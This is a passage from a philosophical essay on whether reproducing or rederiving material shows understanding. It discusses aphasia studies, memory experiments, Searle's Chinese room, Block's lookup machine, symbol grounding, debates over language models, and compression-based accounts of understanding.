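The defender can reply to all these cases by requiring rederivation instead of recall. If Richards forgot a French word, he would have to look it up. If the woman with brain damage forgot a line of a song, she could not work out what the singer was likely to say next. The deletion test would also separate the necessary steps of the puzzle box from the unnecessary ones. A child who forgot the whole procedure but knew that the sticker was in the tube could rediscover the door and the front hole, but she would have no reason to do anything with the bolt.

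Rederivation is a better criterion than recall, but a person can rederive something without the kind of understanding that matters. A French Scrabble dictionary contains verbs in all their forms, such as *chantais*, *chantait* and *chantaient*. If a player forgot *chantait* but had noticed that thousands of other words come in sets with these endings, he could restore it without knowing that it has anything to do with singing. Richards could work this way, though there is no evidence that he does.

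In 1976 Haiganoosh Whitaker described a real patient who did something comparable, a woman with severe dementia who hardly spoke except to echo other people and showed little comprehension. When an examiner said a sentence with a grammatical mistake, she tended to repeat it with the mistake corrected. She repeated sentences that were grammatical but made no sense as they were. Her corrected endings were not in what she had just heard, so she must have produced them from her knowledge of English grammar, much of which she had kept. Someone who tested her only on missing word endings would have found nothing wrong.

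The defender can say that she still understood grammar, in a sense, and that nobody should have expected the test to measure anything else. This seems right, but it limits what rederivation can establish. A system that rederives an item has captured some regularity that leads to it, but there may be several, so the tester has to ask which one the system used.

The same problem arises in mathematics. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2017), in *The “Artificial Mathematician” Objection*, mention Herbert Gelernter's early theorem-proving program, which proved that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. Most school proofs draw an extra line down the middle of the triangle. The program instead compared the triangle ABC, in which AB and AC are equal, with its own mirror image, ACB. Side AB matches AC, AC matches AB, and BC matches CB, so the two triangles are congruent and the angles at B and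 C are equal. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove agree that the move is ingenious, but say that the program did not appreciate this and that ingenuity played no part in how it found the proof. If they are right, a system can find a proof entirely by internal means and still lack an insight that readers get from the proof.

One of the levels described earlier required a person to find the model again "for the right reasons", which would exclude Gelernter's program. But this requirement also changes the criterion, because it concerns how a system produced something, which the product alone cannot show.

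### Understanding without repeating

People with conduction aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows damage to the left side of the brain, seem to show that reproduction is not necessary either. They speak fluently and understand most of what they hear, but they have great trouble repeating it. This is nearly the reverse of the woman who sang, who kept the wording without the meaning, and it suggests that the brain uses partly separate machinery for wording and meaning.

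Juliana Baldo and colleagues (2008), in *It's Either a Cook or a Baker*, tested what such patients retain. Each patient heard a sentence and immediately had to pick it out from three. The patients did well when the two wrong sentences differed clearly in meaning, but often chose badly when the wrong sentences contained words related in meaning to the right ones. Healthy older people showed a similar pattern when the experimenters made them wait before choosing. The patients seem to lose the exact words almost immediately, and other people a little later.

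Whether these patients are a counterexample to the criterion again depends largely on M. If M is the wording, they understand a sentence that they cannot reproduce, so reproduction is not necessary for understanding. If M is what the sentence says, a paraphrase counts as reproduction, and many of the patients can give one. A defender of the criterion should choose the second reading, because hardly anyone can repeat a conversation from this morning word for word, and this does not mean that they failed to understand it.

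Arbitrary facts are a harder case for the reproduction criterion. A learner of French who knows that *chien* means dog understands the word, but if she forgot it, she could not work it out from what she knows about dogs or the rest of French. A learner of German who forgot *Handschuh* (glove) might reassemble it from the words for hand and shoe, but those words are themselves arbitrary. A defender of the criterion can say that a train timetable contains nothing to understand, but cannot say the same of *chien*, because knowing what a word means is among the most ordinary examples of understanding.

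He could allow new observations among the permitted means. A reader who meets sentences in which a *chien* barks, wags its tail and chases a cat will soon work out the meaning again, much as she might have learned it originally. But this shows that she understands the surrounding words, and is little evidence of whether she understood *chien* before she forgot it. He does better to accept that the deletion test suits only connected material, even though the criterion then no longer covers everything that people understand.

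### Proofs that one could not have found

A more serious objection comes from thoroughly connected material. Mathematicians understand many proofs that they would never have discovered. A small example is the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off. The board has 62 squares left, and each domino covers two neighbouring squares.

If two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so each domino covers one black square and one white square, and 31 dominoes need 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. Nearly anyone can follow this proof in a minute, but many of those people would have spent hours trying to place dominoes without thinking about colours.

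If the deletion test removes everything one of them learned from the explanation, she is back to shuffling dominoes. By that standard she never understood the proof, and most mathematicians never understood most of the mathematics they learned from others. A test this deep measures whether a person could have discovered the proof, which is rarer than understanding it.

The defender would let the learner forget the result but keep the method. If she forgets the argument and the answer but remembers that it helps to look at the colours, she will rebuild the proof almost at once. She can also use the idea on a ten-by-ten board, and if she follows the argument she will see that it proves nothing about a board that has lost one black square and one white. Someone who had only memorised the proof might recite it about that board too.

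This answer meets the objection, but the strength of the evidence from a successful rederivation now depends on how much the learner had to rebuild from what she kept. In the domino proof, "look at the colours" is nearly the whole argument, so rederiving the rest is easy and shows little. A fifty-page proof takes a great deal of work to reconstruct from its guiding idea, so rederiving it is much better evidence that she understands.

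Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, hold that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. They take the notion of a plan partly from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan their actions. For the dominoes, the plan would be roughly to find two kinds of square that every domino covers in equal numbers, and then show that the damaged board has unequal numbers of them. On this account, a reader who checked every sentence of the proof and found no mistake, but still wondered why colours came into it, would not yet understand the proof.

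She works out the plan with the proof in front of her, so this account does not require her to have been able to find the proof. But she must still produce something that the text may never state. To that extent, the account keeps the central idea of internal reproduction but applies it to the reasons for the steps instead of the steps themselves.

Delarivière and Van Kerkhove are less demanding. They say that understanding a mathematical object means having the abilities considered appropriate and valuable for it in mathematical practice, with no fixed list of required abilities. Two mathematicians may both understand a theorem even if only one can generalise it and only the other can explain it to students. Jeremy Avigad's *Mathematical understanding* also identifies understanding with abilities to reason, whether the reasoner is a student, a neural network or a whole community of mathematicians.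 On views like these, being able to rediscover a proof counts towards understanding it but isn't required. The chessboard example fits these views better than it fits a strict requirement of rederivation.

### Does understanding help people remember?

Even if reproduction and understanding can occur separately, they usually go together, as psychologists have shown in experiments. In 1972 John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played people a recording of a passage about washing clothes that is nearly impossible to follow without knowing the topic. It begins by calling a procedure simple and telling the listener to arrange things into groups, then mentions piles, facilities and expensive mistakes. *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* explains that the listener cannot tell what most of the words refer to. Once she knows the topic, she can tell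 that the "things" are laundry and the pile is a pile of laundry.

InThinking's *Bransford and Johnson (1972)* describes an experiment with 52 participants. Seventeen never learned the topic of the passage, 17 learned it after the passage had ended, and 18 learned it beforehand. All of them rated their understanding of the passage from 1 to 7, then had five minutes to write down as much as they could recall. Two judges scored the answers against a list of 18 ideas. Participants who knew the topic beforehand gave an average rating of 4.5 and recalled an average of 5.8 ideas, compared with 2.3 and 2.8 for those who never learned it. Those who learned it afterwards did no better, averaging 2.1 and 2.7.

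People who learned the topic only after listening gained nothing from it, although they too could have used what they knew about laundry to fill gaps in their memory. So such gap-filling doesn't explain why the others recalled more. The topic must have helped them while they were listening, when they could connect each sentence with something familiar. The experiment is therefore about recall and provides little evidence about rederivation.

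Bransford and Johnson found much the same with another passage, in which a man serenades a woman high up in a building through a loudspeaker that balloons lift to her window. Listeners who saw a picture of the scene beforehand recalled 8 of 14 ideas on average, compared with 3.6 for those who saw it afterwards and 3.8 for those who heard the passage twice without the picture.

*Perception in Chess* (1973), by William Chase and Herbert Simon, reports a similar finding. A master, a good club player and a beginner looked at a position from a real game, with about 25 pieces, for five seconds and then set up as much of it as they could on an empty board. At the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only three or four and the master had no advantage, so the master's ordinary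 memory was not unusual. Only three people took part, but later researchers have repeated the finding many times. Fernand Gobet and Simon (1996) reviewed the published experiments and found that stronger players do recall slightly more of a random board.

Chase and Simon also timed the players and found that they placed pieces in quick bursts separated by longer pauses. The pieces within a burst tended to be related, for instance because one defended another. Chase and Simon concluded that the master saw the board as a handful of familiar groups, while the beginner saw separate pieces.

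These experiments show that understanding aids reproduction, but "understanding" may not be the right word for what the chess master had. He had seen thousands of games, and a large stock of familiar patterns would give him the same advantage even if he could not say why any of them was good. The laundry experiment avoids this problem because Bransford and Johnson decided who would know the topic. But they measured comprehension by asking people how well they had understood, and people are often wrong about this.

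Neither experiment shows the reverse, that good recall always indicates understanding. As with the 10,000 sums, the strength of the evidence depends on who produces it. A person who can rebuild most of a chess position after five seconds is very probably a strong player, but if Nigel Richards recited a page of Spanish, that would be no evidence that he could order a coffee in the language. People can also understand much that they don't recall, since even the listeners who knew the topic recalled less than a third of the ideas.

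## Thought experiments about memorised rules and lookup tables

The woman who learned new songs after her brain injury could sing them to the end but showed almost no sign of knowing what the words meant. A defender of internal reproduction might therefore require sensible answers as well as the right words. No known patient gives sensible answers on every subject while understanding nothing, so philosophers have imagined such cases. In the best known, a man working entirely in his head answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker but understands none of the language.

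### Searle's room

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle responded to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. For example, a story might describe a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Given general information about restaurants, such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story leaves this out. Some people took this as a sign that the machine understood the story.

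Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room, carrying out the program by hand. He has batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, one batch contains information about restaurants, another a story and another questions about the story. By following the rules, he writes out symbols that correctly answer the questions. He also gets stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, the two sets of answers look equally good, but he understands the English stories and nothing of the Chinese ones.

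The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in two premises. The first is that strong AI, Searle's name for the view he attacks, implies that there is a program that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. If both are true, strong AI is false, so critics have to reject one. Some reject the first and say that running the program creates understanding somewhere, but not necessarily in whoever runs it, while others doubt the second.

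In 1984 Searle gave a more general version of the argument. Programs are purely formal, meaning they operate on symbols by shape alone. Minds have contents, such as the thought that the hamburger was burned. Form is not enough to produce content, so no program is enough to produce a mind. The room is his evidence that form is not enough to produce content.

Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English fully, French less well and German even less, but he understands no Chinese, and he thinks a computer doesn't either. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. But he thinks even a more sophisticated program than Schank's would not understand, because a person could follow its rules, whatever they were, and still not know what the symbols meant.

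### The rulebook in the head

Searle's critics most often answer that the man is only one part of a system, along with the rulebook, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and the symbols and do all the calculations in his head. The man can then work outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system does not understand it either.

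The memorised rulebook is a serious problem for the criterion of internal reproduction. If the system is the man alone, with no outside means, he looks nothing up, unlike Otto with his notebook. Yet he correctly answers questions about the story, including some that the story does not directly settle. A defender could say that Nigel Richards had learned only strings of letters, which contain very little to understand, but stories about people in restaurants contain a good deal.

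Asking for rederivation does not remove the problem. The man has rules rather than a list of answers, so if he forgets an answer he can work it out again, as the rule adder works out 38 + 47. He may also be able to recover a forgotten word. Native speakers can often guess one from its parts or its context, and a rulebook that matches them in every answer must contain rules that lead to the same guesses. He could not recover the English rules if he forgot some of them, because he doesn't know what they are for. But native speakers cannot state most of the grammar they follow, and nobody expects them to reconstruct it after losing it. If Searle is right that the man does not understand Chinese, internal reproduction is not sufficient for understanding, even under the deepest test a native speaker could pass.

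Searle infers from the man's ignorance of Chinese that the system containing him is also ignorant of it, but this does not follow. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* reproduces Ned Block's comparison with a company. Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill never has. If the man memorises the rulebook, the system becomes part of him, but Jack Copeland argues that the man's ignorance still does not show that the system is ignorant. Parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most cricketers could not solve them.

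Block and the philosopher David Cole suggest that the man's head would contain two minds, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Cole imagines more personal questions, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not describe Searle, and his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. If anybody understands the Chinese, it is somebody else, so it is no surprise that Searle doesn't.

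Searle rejects a version of this reply. He argues that the part of him that handles English knows that hamburgers are food, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if a program with suitable inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing. The stomach is a poor comparison, because it cannot answer questions about a story, such as whether a customer ate his hamburger. Searle's stronger objection is that his critics simply assume that something in his head understands Chinese.

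The two-minds reply therefore achieves less than its supporters may want, but it damages the argument. Searle would report that he understood no Chinese whether or not a second mind in his head understood it, so his report is not evidence either way. The reply also shows that a criterion of internal reproduction must specify whose reproduction is being tested. The system that answers in Chinese passes, but the man cannot answer if asked in English what the story was about. The businessman who could not read his own handwriting was in a milder version of this position, since he had knowledge he could not reach by looking at the words.

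Some critics also question the reliability of Searle's intuition that he would understand nothing. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare him with someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does make these waves, but their frequency is far too low for us to see them. A man working through a program by hand might take years to produce one answer, and our intuitions about him may be just as unreliable.

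### Block's stored conversations

Unlike Searle's man, who has to calculate his answers, Block's machine looks them up. To build it, programmers would list every sequence of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list would be enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. They would keep only the sequences that read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that match all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

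A person with a good enough memory could do the same. Block mentions the mnemonist studied by the psychologist Alexander Luria, who could carry on a brilliant philosophical conversation if brilliant philosophers had supplied his lines. He would be relying only on recall and could not work out a line he had forgotten, so he fails the deletion test, which Searle's man passes.

Block's machine could respond sensibly to anything the judge might have typed. His objection therefore applies to defining intelligence as a capacity for sensible behaviour, as well as to defining it by a test. It rules out any purely behavioural definition of understanding, even one that requires correct answers to every question about a subject.

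Block thinks a being can be intelligent without working as we do. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and write for academic journals as we do but turn out to have a quite different psychology, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He considers his machine unintelligent because its processing is so simple. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but the skill belongs to his opponents. Block's objection is that the machine has no skill of its own, wherever its tapes came from. He says a machine with the same tapes would be just as unintelligent if they had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

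*Behaviorism and psychologism* considers the objection that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block discusses two ways a judge might try to go beyond the stored conversations. The judge might ask about yesterday's news, but an intelligent person who had spent 25 years on a desert island couldn't answer either. The judge might also keep talking until the tapes ran out, but people die eventually too, and programmers could in principle make the tapes long enough to outlast any human being.

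### The Summation Room

Levesque thinks these thought experiments persuade people only because they leave the book's contents vague. Memorising some books would teach a person Chinese, such as one that contained a large English–Chinese manual and instructions to translate each question, think of a reply and translate it back. Searle needs a book that would leave its reader without an understanding of Chinese, and Levesque asks whether such a book could exist for a simpler skill, addition. In his Summation Room, a man who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to hand back their totals.

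Suppose the book stores the total of every possible list of twenty ten-digit numbers. If numbers may begin with zeros, there are 10^10 ten-digit numbers and (10^10)^20 = 10^200 possible lists. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to store 10^100 totals. The usual estimate for the observable universe is closer to 10^80, so each atom would have to store even more. A partial book would be useless, because with 10^20 totals, which he took to be about the limit of storage in 2009, the chance that it would contain a randomly chosen list is 1 in 10^180.

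Levesque's column-by-column book, with its table of single-digit sums, is no bigger than a pamphlet. A three-digit running total is always enough, because twenty nines make 180 and the carry is at most 19, so no column exceeds 199.

Nobody could store all the totals, so with any book that could exist, the man must split up the numbers, work on the pieces and combine the results. Levesque argues that a procedure that does this correctly for any list, without help from elsewhere, is addition, however strange it looks. He compares it with a method of multiplying long numbers discovered in 1962, which differs greatly from the one children learn but is still multiplication. A man who memorised any feasible book would therefore know how to add. A long, unrestricted conversation in Chinese is much more complicated than a sum, so Levesque asks why we should believe that anyone could fake it.

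Levesque's argument is strong for addition, but extending it to Chinese is doubtful. Knowing how to add may be nothing more than the ability to get from some numerals to others, but understanding Chinese seems to include knowing what the words are about. Searle could accept everything Levesque says about the pamphlet and add, as he does about his desk adding machine, that calculating is possible without any grasp of meaning. Size is also not an objection to Searle's rulebook, because it contains a program rather than a table of conversations.

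### How far the argument from size goes

Block knew that his machine would be too big to build. He supposed that there are about 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. He argued that this does not matter if the behavioural test is meant as a definition, since one possible exception refutes a definition, even if the laws of physics prevent anyone from building it. One could amend the definition to exclude systems that need exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. But that is a condition on how the system works, so the amended definition would no longer define intelligence by behaviour alone.

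Behavioural tests work much better as evidence of understanding than as a criterion for it. No physical system could pass an addition test on random lists of twenty numbers by storing the totals, so a system that passes must be using some method of calculation. The test doesn't show which method it uses, or whether it knows to carry at sixty when adding minutes.

The protection is weaker in conversation. The figure of 1 in 10^180 assumes that the tester is equally likely to choose any list, which is easy to arrange with numbers. People who talk to a machine tend to ask the same things, so a small store of answers to common questions will cover far more of what they ask than it would if they chose questions at random. Block proposes a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like those of Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist. It would only have to do as well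 as real people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. A good conversation test must therefore include questions that nobody is likely to have asked before.

### Intentionality

Searle says that the man with the rulebook understands no Chinese because he lacks the intentionality that native speakers have. Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, but to the man the Chinese characters are not about anything. Searle thinks that brains produce intentionality through their biology, much as plants produce sugar by photosynthesis. He thinks a program can only simulate this process without producing intentionality, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm produces no rain.

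The comparison with rain assumes that understanding depends on what a system is made of. Some things depend instead on how a system is organised. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) ask whether an artificial heart is a simulated heart or just a heart made of different materials. David Chalmers parodies Searle's more general argument by reasoning that a recipe consists only of symbols, that symbols are not enough to make anything crumbly, and that nobody could therefore make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. But following a recipe changes real ingredients, just as running a program changes the state of a real machine.

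Searle later replied that computation is a matter of interpretation. We could interpret the movements of molecules in a wall as a word-processing program, he said, so being a computer is not a real physical property that could explain a mind. Block and Chalmers answer that the wall is not a computer, because a computer would have gone through different states, specified by its program, if its input had been different, and nothing comparable is true of the wall. This seems right, but it only shows that a running program is a real physical process. It does not explain how anything in that process comes to be about hamburgers.

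### Symbol grounding and the octopus

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, looks for the explanation in the senses. As Nunes and Antunes recount, he compares a symbol system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) he proposed that a system should learn some words by picking out the things they name, and build the others from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will recognise the first one she sees.

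Searle had already considered putting the computer in a robot with a camera. He argued that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man would not know they came from a camera. Harnad answers that sensing is not symbol manipulation. The man can memorise a rulebook, but he cannot memorise a camera or become one by following rules, so Searle's response to the systems reply, in which the man memorises the whole system, does not work against the whole robot.

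Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict how one speaker will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It manages small talk well, but one day the other islander says a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot help. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, and they argue that a system trained only on words cannot learn it.

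The bear is a weak part of the octopus story. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they have learned from millions of passages about both, while the octopus had only two people's messages. A supporter of Bender and Koller can reply that good advice is no proof of meaning, since the man in the Chinese room gives good answers too. That is a fair reply, but it means the bear no longer works as a test, and the argument then rests only on the principle that words alone cannot supply meaning.

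Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen challenge that principle in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They draw on the philosopher Hilary Putnam's observation that, although he could not tell an elm from a beech, his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community whose members had dealt with the trees. A model's words may refer in the same way if it learns them from such a community. One can object that Putnam could at least recognise a tree. Referring to something may also require less than understanding it. A person who has heard only that a *quark* is something physicists study can use the word to refer to quarks while understanding almost nothing about them.

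### Conscious grasp

On another view, the man's answers lack the conscious thought that normally goes with them. David Bourget, in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017), considers a person with no colour vision who believes that ripe tomatoes are red. She can draw the usual inferences, such as that a green tomato isn't ripe, but there is a sense in which she doesn't grasp what she believes. Bourget argues that conscious experience explains this better than any difference in the inferences people can draw. Searle holds a related view, that a state with real intentionality must at least be able to become conscious.

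Consciously grasping a thought is different from feeling that one has understood it. People often feel they understand how a helicopter works when they are wrong about it, and someone can consciously grasp a thought and feel unsure about it. The view also doesn't imply that a mathematician stops understanding her theorem when she falls asleep, because a defender can say that understanding is the ability to have the conscious thought.

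A harder objection is that nobody else could check whether a system has conscious understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes creatures that behave exactly as we do but have no conscious experience. Nobody could tell them from us, so evolution could not have favoured conscious creatures over them, and it is unclear what conscious understanding adds. A defender can answer that pain is also private and nobody thinks it unimportant for that reason. This answer defends the view that understanding is conscious grasp, but an examiner can still test only a system's behaviour and whatever she can find inside it.

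### Two recent verdicts on language models

Harnad applied his view to chatbots in *Language Writ Large* (2025). He argues that ChatGPT does not understand because it lacks the direct connection, through the senses and action, that ties our words to things. Its abilities surprised him, and he suggests that regularities in language, visible only in enormous quantities of text, let a system do so much without grounding. Many current models also learn from images, which weakens the claim that they have only words. Harnad could reply that learning from labelled pictures is still very different from how a child learns about dogs by interacting with them.

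Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They argue that we should start from plain observations of what a language model does, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from how it works or from a theory of the mind. They reason that something that answers a question knows things, and that something that knows things has beliefs, and conclude that such models have understanding as well as beliefs, desires and intentions. They also discuss things that models supposedly lack, including grounding and a body, and argue in each case either that models have it or that understanding does not require it. They leave consciousness out of their argument.

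Block's machine is an obvious difficulty for Cappelen and Dever, since a judge would also say that it answered her questions. They offer their observations as evidence, not as a definition, so they can reply that no such machine will ever exist and that a language model has far too little storage to hold every conversation. This reply works for questions that are new to the model. The argument from storage doesn't help when the answers were in the training text, because the model may have stored them.

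## Prediction and compression as criteria

A large language model is usually too small to store the text it learned from, let alone every possible conversation, so whatever it keeps has to be shorter than that text. Some researchers think this constraint forces the model to understand its subject matter, and a few hold that understanding simply is having a short description of the facts.

Information theory, the mathematics of messages and codes, closely links two criteria for judging a system: how well it predicts and how briefly it can describe the facts.

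### Why a good predictor is also a good compressor

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use a weather example to show that nobody needs to store or send what they can predict. An observer has to report every hour whether it is raining. If neither she nor the reader of her reports knows anything about the weather, she needs 24 symbols a day. If both know that a cold front brings six hours of rain, she can send just the hour the rain begins and any exceptions, and the reader can fill in the rest.

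Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, made the relation between prediction and compression exact. An outcome to which the predictor assigns probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to encode, where a bit is a single yes-or-no choice. An outcome with probability 1 takes no bits, one with probability 1/2 takes one, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The length of a message is the sum of the bits for its outcomes. The receiver can decode it because she runs the same predictor, so she knows which outcomes have the short codes.

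Training a language model to make the right continuation of each passage more probable also shortens the code for that passage. Conversely, one can use a file compressor to make predictions by treating the continuation that adds the fewest bits to the compressed file as the most likely. Queloz and Beckmann report that Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used a standard compressor in this way to generate new data, though the output was noisy.

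### Counting the bits

A fair measure of compression has to include the length of the predictor, so the usual measure is L(M) + L(D|M). L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model M. L(D|M) is the number needed to write down the data D for someone who already has the model, which means specifying everything the model fails to predict. The model compresses the data if the sum is smaller than L(D), the length of the data without any model.

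Let D be the 10,000 answers to the sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99, in a fixed order. Each answer is one of 199 numbers, so it takes about 7.64 bits (log2 199), and the whole list takes about 76,000 bits. The table adder's model is that list. L(D|M) is zero because the model gets every answer right, but L(M) is about 76,000 bits, so the table adder has compressed nothing. The rule adder stores 100 answers from 0 to 18, at about 4.25 bits (log2 19) each, or about 425 bits in all. If its carrying rule takes a hundred characters of eight bits each, the total is about 1,200 bits, or about a sixtieth of the list.

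A rule adder without its carrying rule gives 75 for 47 + 38. Its answer is ten too low whenever the units digits add up to ten or more, which happens in 4,500 of the 10,000 sums. Its L(D|M) is about 9,900 bits, the length needed to mark which answers need the extra ten. Adding a carrying rule of 800 bits makes those 9,900 bits unnecessary, so the longer model gives a much shorter total description.

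A coder with no rule for addition could still shorten the list a little by giving common answers short codes and rare ones long codes. The answer 99, for example, occurs a hundred times and 0 only once. Such a code would bring the list down to about 73,700 bits, not counting the key to the codes. It would use a real regularity in the answers without connecting any answer to its question.

The rule's advantage grows with the range of the sums. A table for numbers up to 999 would take about 11 million bits, while a rule adder that repeats its step for every column needs no more bits than before.

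These lengths depend partly on the language used to write the model. In a language that already has a plus sign, the rule adder is one character long. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes a length by at most a fixed amount, however long the data. That amount is negligible for a million facts, but for a dozen it can decide which model looks shorter.

### Comprehension as compression

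The mathematician Gregory Chaitin stated the strongest view, which Queloz and Beckmann quote: "understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" For Chaitin, a string of data has a pattern if something shorter than a complete copy can reproduce it, and is otherwise random. A theory is then like a short program that reproduces the facts. A theory as long as the facts, such as the table adder's table, explains nothing.

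Daniel Wilkenfeld turned the idea into a philosophical account in *Understanding as Compression* (2018). On his view, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she has a representation, and a process for using it, that together yield useful information about the phenomenon at a smaller description length. The rule adder's representation is its 100 digit sums, and its process is the column-by-column procedure. The measure has to include both because a table is almost all representation and an adder that works by counting is almost all process.

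Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, applied the idea to language models. He describes text as a "projection of the world" and argues that a system can't predict text really well without working out what produced it. His example is a detective story in which the next word is the name of the murderer. To predict it, a reader has to sort the facts from the lies and work out who had a motive.

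Sutskever's argument is convincing for a perfect predictor. But real training rewards a lower average loss, and the murderer's name is one word in a novel of perhaps 80,000. A model that can spell, punctuate and continue a sentence in the author's style will have compressed nearly all of the book without having learned anything about the murder. Training does push the model towards solving the crime, but only weakly, and we can't tell from the argument how far a particular model has got.

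### Kepler and the stenographer

Queloz and Beckmann accept that understanding and compression are closely connected but deny that they are the same. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for two decades, and Johannes Kepler condensed the records into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed the records by abbreviating recurring terms, but unlike Kepler's laws, this would not have improved anyone's understanding of the planets.

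Queloz and Beckmann start from why people care who understands what. We depend on pilots, doctors and mechanics, and we want to find those with robust competence, who will succeed reliably in unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones. This is hard to check directly because we see only a small part of anyone's record, mostly under routine conditions. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that the concept of understanding developed as a proxy for robust competence. A driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge reaches red, but a mechanic who can explain how the coolant circulates, and what happens if the thermostat sticks, shows within a minute that he will probably cope with a fault he has never seen. We can use the same test to find people worth learning from.

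This fits the finding that people are more willing to say that someone understands when they would defer to that person. It remains a conjecture about how a concept arose, and is difficult to test. It also doesn't reduce understanding to competence, though some philosophers do. Queloz and Beckmann reserve "understanding" for competence that is based on how knowledge is organised. Kepler's reliable predictions had that basis, whereas Achilles was reliably good in battle mainly because he was strong and fast.

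They base understanding on a mental model, an idea they take from the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943). A mental model is an internal structure whose parts are related to one another much as the parts of the subject are. On their definition, a system understands a subject if and only if it has such a model and the model helps it predict and compress data about the subject. Understanding is deeper when the model is more compressed, more accurate and applicable to more data. A model makes the facts less surprising, so they take fewer bits to encode, and compression is therefore a by-product of understanding. They call this compression the model's "representational shadow".

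This explains what the stenographer lacks. Her abbreviations depend on a regularity in Brahe's notation, whereas Kepler's laws depend on a regularity in the motion of the planets. Her method might work on another catalogue in the same notation, but she could never use it to predict where Venus will be next month. Queloz and Beckmann say the same about an ordinary .zip program, a common example of compression without understanding. It detects repeated strings and common symbols, but these are patterns in the file rather than in what the file describes. The coder that gave short codes to common sums was doing much the same.

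The reply shifts the difficulty to deciding whose structure a system has captured. This is easy for the adders and for Kepler, because we already know how addition and orbits work. In a language model, regularities of the text and of the world it describes are mixed together, and Queloz and Beckmann think the question to ask is which of these the model has captured.

They also warn that patterns in notation aren't always shallow. Logicians discovered that they could replace "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives with one, "not both" (↑). "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Using one connective lowers L(M), but ordinary statements get longer, so L(D|M) rises and the system is worse for everyday reasoning. For someone studying logic itself, though, discovering that one connective is enough is an advance.

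### Why human understanding is simple enough to teach

Accurate prediction alone does not require a simple model, and it would favour a more complex one if the added complexity improved accuracy. Queloz and Beckmann therefore weight the length of the model by λ and minimise L(D|M) + λL(M), where D should ideally be future data. A physicist looking for a unifying law may set λ high, and an ethnographer who cares about the details of one culture may set it low.

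Human beings have several reasons to give compression fairly high weight. Our memories are small, and we have to be able to manipulate a model in thought. Queloz and Beckmann think this explains why our models are manageable, but not why we prize a handful of principles that fit on a page. They explain that preference by our need to share understanding with other people. An expert who wants our trust has to display her understanding quickly, and a teacher has to convey it through speech and writing, which can carry only limited information. A system trained only for accuracy doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to follow. They place many neural networks and large climate models in this class.

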